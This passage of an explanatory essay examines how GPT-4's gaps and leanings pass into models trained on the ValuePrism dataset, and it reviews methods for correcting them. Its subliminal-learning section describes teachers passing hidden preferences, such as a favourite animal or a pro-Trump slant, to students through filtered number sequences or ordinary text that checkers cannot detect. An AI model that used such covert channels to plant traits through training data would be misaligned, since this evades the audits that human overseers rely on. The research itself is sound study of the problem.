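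They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data made the gap smaller, and it took roughly 100,000 to offset the difference. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models had a wide gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

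Kaleido trained on 874,000 examples, so GPT-4's lists probably have the most influence in situations like those in the dataset, and Flan-T5's leanings have more influence where there are few examples. The comparison with reward models is loose, because they learn to score text and Kaleido learned to write it. Flan-T5's influence could also help, by supplying a consideration that GPT-4 left out. Comparing the five versions of Kaleido can't show how large that influence is, because all five started from Flan-T5. Measuring it would require training a model from a different family on exactly the same lists.

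### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

In the cases so far, a reader who studied enough of GPT-4's lists could in principle have spotted every leaning that came from the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where a reader could not, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose the teacher's. They held that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model.

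Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on for each large block of them. The rank sets how many independent directions of change the add-on allows. In their experiments, students picked up the preference most strongly at intermediate ranks and not at all when the researchers fine-tuned every parameter. The preference was also fragile. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training, and in 13% without it, compared with 9% for an untrained model.

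About five months later, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected the claim about LoRA. It points out that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. With the best learning rate at each rank, students with the lowest ranks picked up the preference most strongly. After 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned student also picked up the preference strongly. LoRA therefore makes the effect appear with less data but isn't necessary for it.

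The effect also varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the original result on Qwen and extended it to politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a pro-Trump teacher named Trump 78% of the time, against 0.06% for one trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. Gemma showed a weaker effect and the European model Ministral almost none. A simple classifier could hardly tell the biased teacher's numbers from the ordinary teacher's, scoring 0.53 where 0.50 is chance, so a human checker would probably have missed the difference too.

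The student doesn't always pick up the teacher's exact preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tracked 30 possible answers at a time and found that some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one in 678 of 900 cases. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". An audit that looks only for the teacher's known leaning could miss a shift towards a related answer.

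### From GPT-4 to Flan-T5

These experiments mostly paired a teacher and student of the same model family, whereas GPT-4 and Flan-T5 come from different companies. The evidence on transfer between families depends on the kind of text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between families through number sequences. In one of its tests, with an OLMo teacher and a Qwen student, the student named the teacher's animal no more often than an untrained Qwen did, whether the animal was a cat, a dog or a tiger.

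Preferences do pass between model families through ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues instructed a teacher to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer a wide range of everyday requests. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject, then used a second model, told what to look for, to remove subtler hints. Students from other families still picked up the preference. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, connect this to the breadth of the requests. According to Feng and colleagues, later work traced the transfer to faint cues in the wording, which people and models could often identify by reading the data. On that account, the signal is in the visible text but spread too thinly to be found by checking answers one at a time.

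Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with political and religious leanings. They had Llama models that leaned towards one group or the other answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on these answers and compared students of opposite teachers. In every combination, each student agreed with its teacher's group more than the other student did. This held even for survey questions not used to train the teachers. The effect was weakest for the Qwen student. Part of the difference between the two results might be because Liu and colleagues trained the leanings into their teachers, while the OLMo teacher was only instructed to love an animal.

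GPT-4's lists resemble the second kind of data much more than the first. They cover 31,000 varied situations and include about 219,000 written explanations, whose tone and word choice can vary widely. Kaleido was also trained on more examples than the 500,000 at which Feng and colleagues saw full fine-tuning pass on a preference, so the argument about LoRA matters little here. Its main protection is probably the change of model family, which seems to work for number sequences but not reliably for prose.

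Still, a hidden signal is hardly needed to explain a leaning in Kaleido. ValuePrism is about values, so GPT-4's preferences are in the names it chose, how often it chose them and the labels it attached. The human checks could not catch this kind of slant because workers judged one item at a time. Finding it requires counting the items across thousands of lists and comparing the counts with how often people raise them. Hidden transfer would matter more for preferences unrelated to the lists, such as a favourite country or company. To look for those, a researcher could compare how Kaleido and the original Flan-T5 answer the same unrelated questions.

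### How a student can list more than its teacher

All this suggests that Kaleido should contain less knowledge than GPT-4, yet crowdworkers judged Kaleido's lists more complete. This is probably because GPT-4 omits many considerations at random. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that GPT-4 lists a consideration in 10 of 50 similar situations (20%) and omits it in the other 40. For Kaleido, the consideration makes up about 2.9% of the correct answers for situations like these, well above the 1% that guarantees it a place among the 100 candidates. If GPT-4 lists it in only 2% of all situations, it scores about 0.91 on relevance. Kaleido can then list it for all 50 situations, including the 40 where GPT-4 left it out.

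By the same calculation, the student loses this advantage when its teacher rarely mentions a consideration. If the teacher mentions it 20% of the time, the student pools similar situations and learns to include it regularly. At 2%, the student may drop it altogether, and at zero it has no examples to learn from. So a student can make up for its teacher's inconsistency, but it will tend to omit what its teacher rarely mentions even more often. The crowdworkers' comparison can't reveal those omissions, because each worker saw only the two lists, and a consideration missing from both does not count against either.

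Kaleido can also write names that may never have appeared in GPT-4's lists. For a driver who honks ten times at someone who cut in, it listed a "Right to peaceful enjoyment of the road" and a "Duty to express displeasure". The first seems to apply a phrase from property law to driving. A search of ValuePrism would show whether GPT-4 ever used it, but even if it didn't, this is a new wording more than a new concern.

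An outside test by Ye and colleagues gives better evidence. Kaleido judged the relevance of 50 values that do not appear in ValuePrism slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo did. It seems to recognize values well beyond those GPT-4 named, but because recognizing a value is easier than thinking of one, the lists Kaleido generates probably extend much less far.

### Later models that learned from ValuePrism

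Other models have since learned from the same lists, and some are now used as measuring instruments. Ye and colleagues built ValueLlama, the 8-billion-parameter student that outscored Kaleido and GPT-4 Turbo in that test. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on relevance and valence, two of Kaleido's four tasks, using ValuePrism data and items from psychological questionnaires.

ValueLlama is one part of a system that estimates people's values from what they write. The system cuts a text into pieces of about 250 word fragments, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, turns each piece into short statements that reveal what the writer notices or cares about. Someone who writes about a planned park might mention the fun it will bring or the cost of building it, and each points to a different value. For every statement and every value under study, ValueLlama estimates the relevance. If relevance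 is above 0.5 and the likeliest label is "supports" or "opposes", the statement's score is

score = P(supports) − P(opposes)

The system then averages the scores for each value over all of a person's statements. Ye and colleagues applied it to 791 blogs and to the output of 17 language models. On the blogs, 87% of the scores for single statements had the same direction as the writer's average. The scores correlated very weakly with those from an older method that counts value-related words, at between 0.04 and 0.09 for the same broad value. Ye and colleagues attribute some of the mismatch to the older method's errors, such as counting "money" as a sign of the writer's values when the writer had only found some.

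GPT-4's omissions can enter this system through the relevance step. If the system scores a value's relevance to a statement at 0.5 or below, it treats that statement as not measuring the value. A value that GPT-4 left off lists where it belonged could therefore be missing from the profile of a blogger who holds it. The questionnaire items may counteract this, because psychologists wrote them to match particular values. But they can help only with the values that the questionnaires cover, and only in the statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted from the text.

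ValueLlama also has a different base model from Kaleido, so comparing the two could have helped to separate GPT-4's influence from that of pretraining. But ValueLlama was also trained on questionnaire data and differs in size, so any difference between the two students could come from Llama, the questionnaires or the change in size. Training a second Llama on ValuePrism alone would take little compute and help to isolate the effect of the questionnaires.

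## Correcting for the teacher's blind spots

A correction to a model-written dataset can remove bad items, add missing ones or change how often each item appears. Only adding items can fill a blind spot, and that requires a source that shows what is missing.

### Filtering with a critic

The ValuePrism team could have trained a critic on human judgments for about as much as it spent on GPT-4. West and colleagues paid crowdworkers 17 cents per task, so the 10,000 judgments behind their critic cost at most $1,700. Sorensen and colleagues paid about 2 cents per judgment when workers rated Kaleido's labels and explanations, 7 cents in the quality study and 11.5 cents in the agreement study. At those rates, 10,000 judgments would cost between $220 and $1,150, compared with $1,044 for generating the whole dataset.

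The ValuePrism team had already bought about 65,000 judgments for its quality study. About 2,000 were rejections, roughly as many as West and colleagues used to train their critic. But West and colleagues' workers agreed moderately well on which items were bad, while ValuePrism's workers hardly agreed at all, so a critic trained on ValuePrism's rejections would mostly learn noise.

A useful critic needs examples that people reject for the same reasons, and weak models can supply them. Crowdworkers rejected 28% of the valence labels from the smallest version of Kaleido, and they agreed with one another much more than in the quality study. The question's wording also matters. Asking people whether they personally agree with a claim would produce many rejections, but it would train the critic to delete unpopular claims, such as the tenant's duty to tip a landlord, and ValuePrism would lose the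 minority views it was meant to include.

Filtering would also help less than it did for Rao and colleagues, whose moral contexts contained far more obvious errors than GPT-4's lists do. It can't raise coverage. In the speeding example, a perfect filter could raise validity from 75% to 100%, but coverage would stay at 60% because a filter can't add the missing ambulance.

A critic can still help indirectly by removing the extra rubbish that comes with generating more text. If GPT-4 includes a consideration in 10% of its lists, ten lists for the same situation have a 65% chance of containing it at least once. The chance is only 10% for a consideration that GPT-4 includes in 1% of its lists, and zero for one that it never includes. A critic trained on human judgments of relevance could also replace Kaleido's relevance score, which partly learned to reject whatever GPT-4 had left out.

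### Sampling values from people's reasons

Russo and colleagues found that models and Reddit commenters differ in the balance of values they use, and developed Dynamic Moral Profiling to narrow this gap. Before a model judges a dilemma, it receives a few weighted values drawn at random from those that commenters raise on the same topic.

The method starts from the 60 values the team had identified and each value's share of the commenters' mentions, written G₀. It then fits a separate set of shares for each topic t:

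G_t ∼ Dirichlet(α · G₀), with α = 10

A Dirichlet distribution generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. The sets centre on G₀, and a larger α keeps them closer to it. Autonomy accounts for 5.5% of commenters' mentions. The standard deviation of its share is 6.9 points with α at 10 and would be 0.7 points with α at 1,000.

A low α therefore lets the comments on each topic decide. Russo and colleagues don't give their fitting formula, but in the standard one the share of value k in a topic is

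(α · g_k + n_k) / (α + n)

where g_k is the value's share in G₀, n_k is how often commenters on the topic mention it, and n is their total number of mentions. Setting α to 10 is like adding ten mentions spread according to the overall shares. If family makes up 3% of all mentions but 80 of the 1,000 on a topic, its fitted share is 8.0%.

For each dilemma, the program draws as many profiles as there are human judgments, about 32 on average. A profile might be family 0.5, honesty 0.3 and loyalty 0.2. The program prompts the model to base its judgment entirely on the profile, and the model returns a verdict and a reason.

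The reported 64.3% gain in alignment is in verdicts, measured by comparing the share of people who call an action acceptable with the share of a model's answers that do. These shares differed by 22 percentage points on average with the best earlier method and by 8 with Dynamic Moral Profiling. The models also cited more varied values. Their ten most frequent values made up 51.3% of mentions, down from 81.6%, compared with 35.2% for people.

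Three things weaken this evidence:

- Russo and colleagues built the profiles from all the human reasons in the dataset, including those for the dilemmas in the test.
- A model that has just received a list of values will naturally mention them, so some of the added variety comes directly from the prompt.
- In the most contested dilemmas, the average miss fell from 31 points to 5, which is surprisingly low. With 32 answers per dilemma, a model whose chance of saying "acceptable" exactly matched the commenters' split would still miss by about seven points, through chance alone.

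The whole study cost only $556, but the method needs a large collection of human reasons sorted by topic. Models also influence the content still. Kaleido extracted the values from the comments, so G₀ leaves out any concern that Kaleido missed. The profile contains only the names and weights of values, so what a value such as loyalty implies in a particular dilemma depends on the model.

Russo and colleagues tested their method on verdicts with short reasons, and nobody knows how well it would work for full lists of values, rights and duties. To try it on ValuePrism, a team could have GPT-4 write several lists for each situation, each with a different profile, and merge them. This might bring out values that GPT-4 can generate but rarely does.

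### Turning survey answers into training data

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) takes its human input from the Integrated Values Survey, which is based on interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries. The team sorted the survey questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. The released dataset covers 20 countries, with 100 respondents from each, chosen to match the country's mix of sex, age and education.

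For each respondent and question group, a language model received the person's demographic details, the questions and the answers. It wrote five triplets, each consisting of a request for advice, a response that fits the person's answers and a response that goes against them. A second prompt expanded the responses to the length of a normal chatbot answer. In one triplet, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred response advises against it and suggests reporting the danger through official channels.

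Agarwal and colleagues put the total at roughly 500,000 triplets, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five triplets each give only 410,000.

The first of three evaluations checked whether the rewriting preserved the survey's information. A simple classifier picked a respondent's country from five options with 89.4% accuracy using the original answers and 78.0% using the triplets, compared with 20% for guessing. People within a country differed about as much in the triplets as in the original answers. The researchers also read 50 triplets and judged 98% faithful to the respondent's answers, though they found occasional lapses elsewhere, such as a cannabis shop in Japan.

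For the second evaluation, they used DPO to train Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared the models with GLOBE, an older study that scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7. Training reduced the average distance from the country's GLOBE scores by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). For India, the distance fell from 1.30 points to 0.94. Telling the model without this training which country the user came from reduced the distance by only 1.4% to 6.3%.

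In the third, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of answers and chose the one more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's answer over the original model's in 66% of comparisons. The figure was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance. The researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so people would probably notice less difference on ordinary questions.

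In another experiment, the team generated a second dataset for India with the same models and prompts, but replaced the survey respondents with invented Indian personas. With about 5,000 triplets from each source, the personas reduced the distance from India's scores by 7.0%, and the survey answers reduced it by 18.1%. The models evidently contained some information about Indian values, but the real answers added information that the models did not supply on their own.

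Most of the differences between countries disappeared in training, however. The real profiles of the five countries were 0.494 points apart on average, but the five trained models were 0.089 apart, or 18% of that distance. The models had moved closer to their targets while staying close to each other, so much of the improvement probably came from a shift they all shared. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers preserved 23% of the spread after one pass through the data and 30% after two. A team that corrects its dataset can therefore lose much of the correction in training.

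PLURAL's human answers also cost little because other organizations had already paid for the interviews. But the survey records only positions, and the reasons come from the model. The respondent behind the strike example gave answers that implied caution, and the model supplied the arguments about losing a job and supporting a family. So models wrote the kind of content that ValuePrism collects. A survey can show that GPT-4 underrates obedience in children or the duty to defend one's country, but it would reveal a missing ambulance only if someone had thought to ask about it.

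### Rewarding a model for covering more views

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train small models to give many viewpoints in one answer. The targets are GPT-4's explanations from ValuePrism, with some additions by Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, although the researchers call them "human reference perspectives".

The researchers first removed redundant explanations, which they found in 16,123 of ValuePrism's 31,028 lists (52%). This left 3,531 lists with fewer than five perspectives. They dropped the shortest of these and used Qwen3-14B to bring the rest up to five. This added about 4,100 perspectives, which people reviewed and lightly edited.

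For example, merging GPT-4's eight considerations in the speeding entry leaves about four, so Qwen3-14B would write a fifth. That one might be about the ambulance, or it might be a general point that GPT-4 also left out.

The models first learned the answer format from 16,000 examples that Qwen3-14B had written. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each answer a according to

R(a) = α_cov · r_cov(a) + α_uniq · r_uniq(a) + R_fmt(a)

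The first term, r_cov, is the share of reference perspectives that the answer covers. A program pairs a perspective in the answer with a reference only if each is the other's closest match and they are similar enough. The second term, r_uniq, is the share of the answer's perspectives that differ from one another, and R_fmt rewards the correct layout. Coverage can add up to 1.5 to the reward, uniqueness up to 0.3 and layout up to 0.2. The rewards rise in steps, but if they rose in a straight line, a correctly laid out answer that covered three of five references without repetition would earn 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. Adding a good point that is missing from the references would earn nothing more.

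Uniqueness mattered despite its small weight. Without it, the answers kept getting longer during training, because a model could raise its coverage by writing more. Raising the weight on uniqueness until the weights were equal lowered the coverage score on the easiest questions from 54.6 to 43.7.

The table compares the trained models with models that were only instructed to give several perspectives. The first test uses the ValuePrism references. The second uses an adjusted version of OvertonBench, the benchmark of coverage based on human judgments, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

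| Model | ValuePrism references, instruction only | ValuePrism references, trained | OvertonBench, instruction only | OvertonBench, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 34.0 | – | 0.421 | – |
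| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

Training raised every model's scores on both tests, by between 72% and 115% on the ValuePrism references and by between 8% and 27% on OvertonBench. All four trained models beat GPT-5.4 on the ValuePrism references, but none did on OvertonBench.

The models had therefore learned to present several views, which helps on any test, but also to copy GPT-4's way of stating them, which helps only on the first test. The OvertonBench gains are better evidence that the gap with people narrowed. The method also takes little compute to use, because a single small model writes the answer without extra prompting.

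The same training could target people's views if people wrote the reference lists, since the reward formula works with any list. A human-written list would cost roughly $2.60, assuming that writing takes five times as long as judging, so one list for each of the about 12,000 situations in the reinforcement stage would cost around $31,000. Covering the rarer considerations would take several people per situation and multiply that cost.

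### Using several teachers

Another way to widen a dataset is to use several teacher models, in the hope that one lists what another omits. How well this works depends on whether the models miss the same things. Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of listing a consideration. If their omissions are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one will list it. If similar training makes them tend to all list it or all omit it, the chance stays near 20%.

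Russo and colleagues' results suggest that models lean in much the same way. One of their baselines was a council of ten models from six families, which took turns judging each dilemma. The council's verdicts differed from the human split by 22 points on average, compared with 23 for the best single model, OpenAI's o1. The test measured verdicts, so the ten models might still produce more varied lists of considerations.

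The way a team combines its teachers also affects how often rare considerations appear in the dataset. Agarwal and colleagues picked one of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 or DeepSeek-v3.2) at random for each piece of text, to keep any single model's bias from dominating. They report no comparison with a version written by one model. Random choice dilutes rare contributions. If only one of the three models ever raises a consideration, and does so in 30% of its lists, the consideration ends up in 10% of the combined dataset. Having all three write a list for every situation and merging the lists would keep it at 30%, at roughly three times the cost. For ValuePrism, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, that would have been about $3,100. A majority vote among the teachers would remove the consideration entirely.

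Teachers that learned from different people should add more than teachers from different companies. Modular Pluralism applies this idea by combining six small models trained on text from different communities. In the comparison on OvertonBench, it scored 0.389, higher than three of the four small models given only an instruction but lower than GPT-OSS alone. A larger model wrote the final answers and could leave out anything the six contributed.
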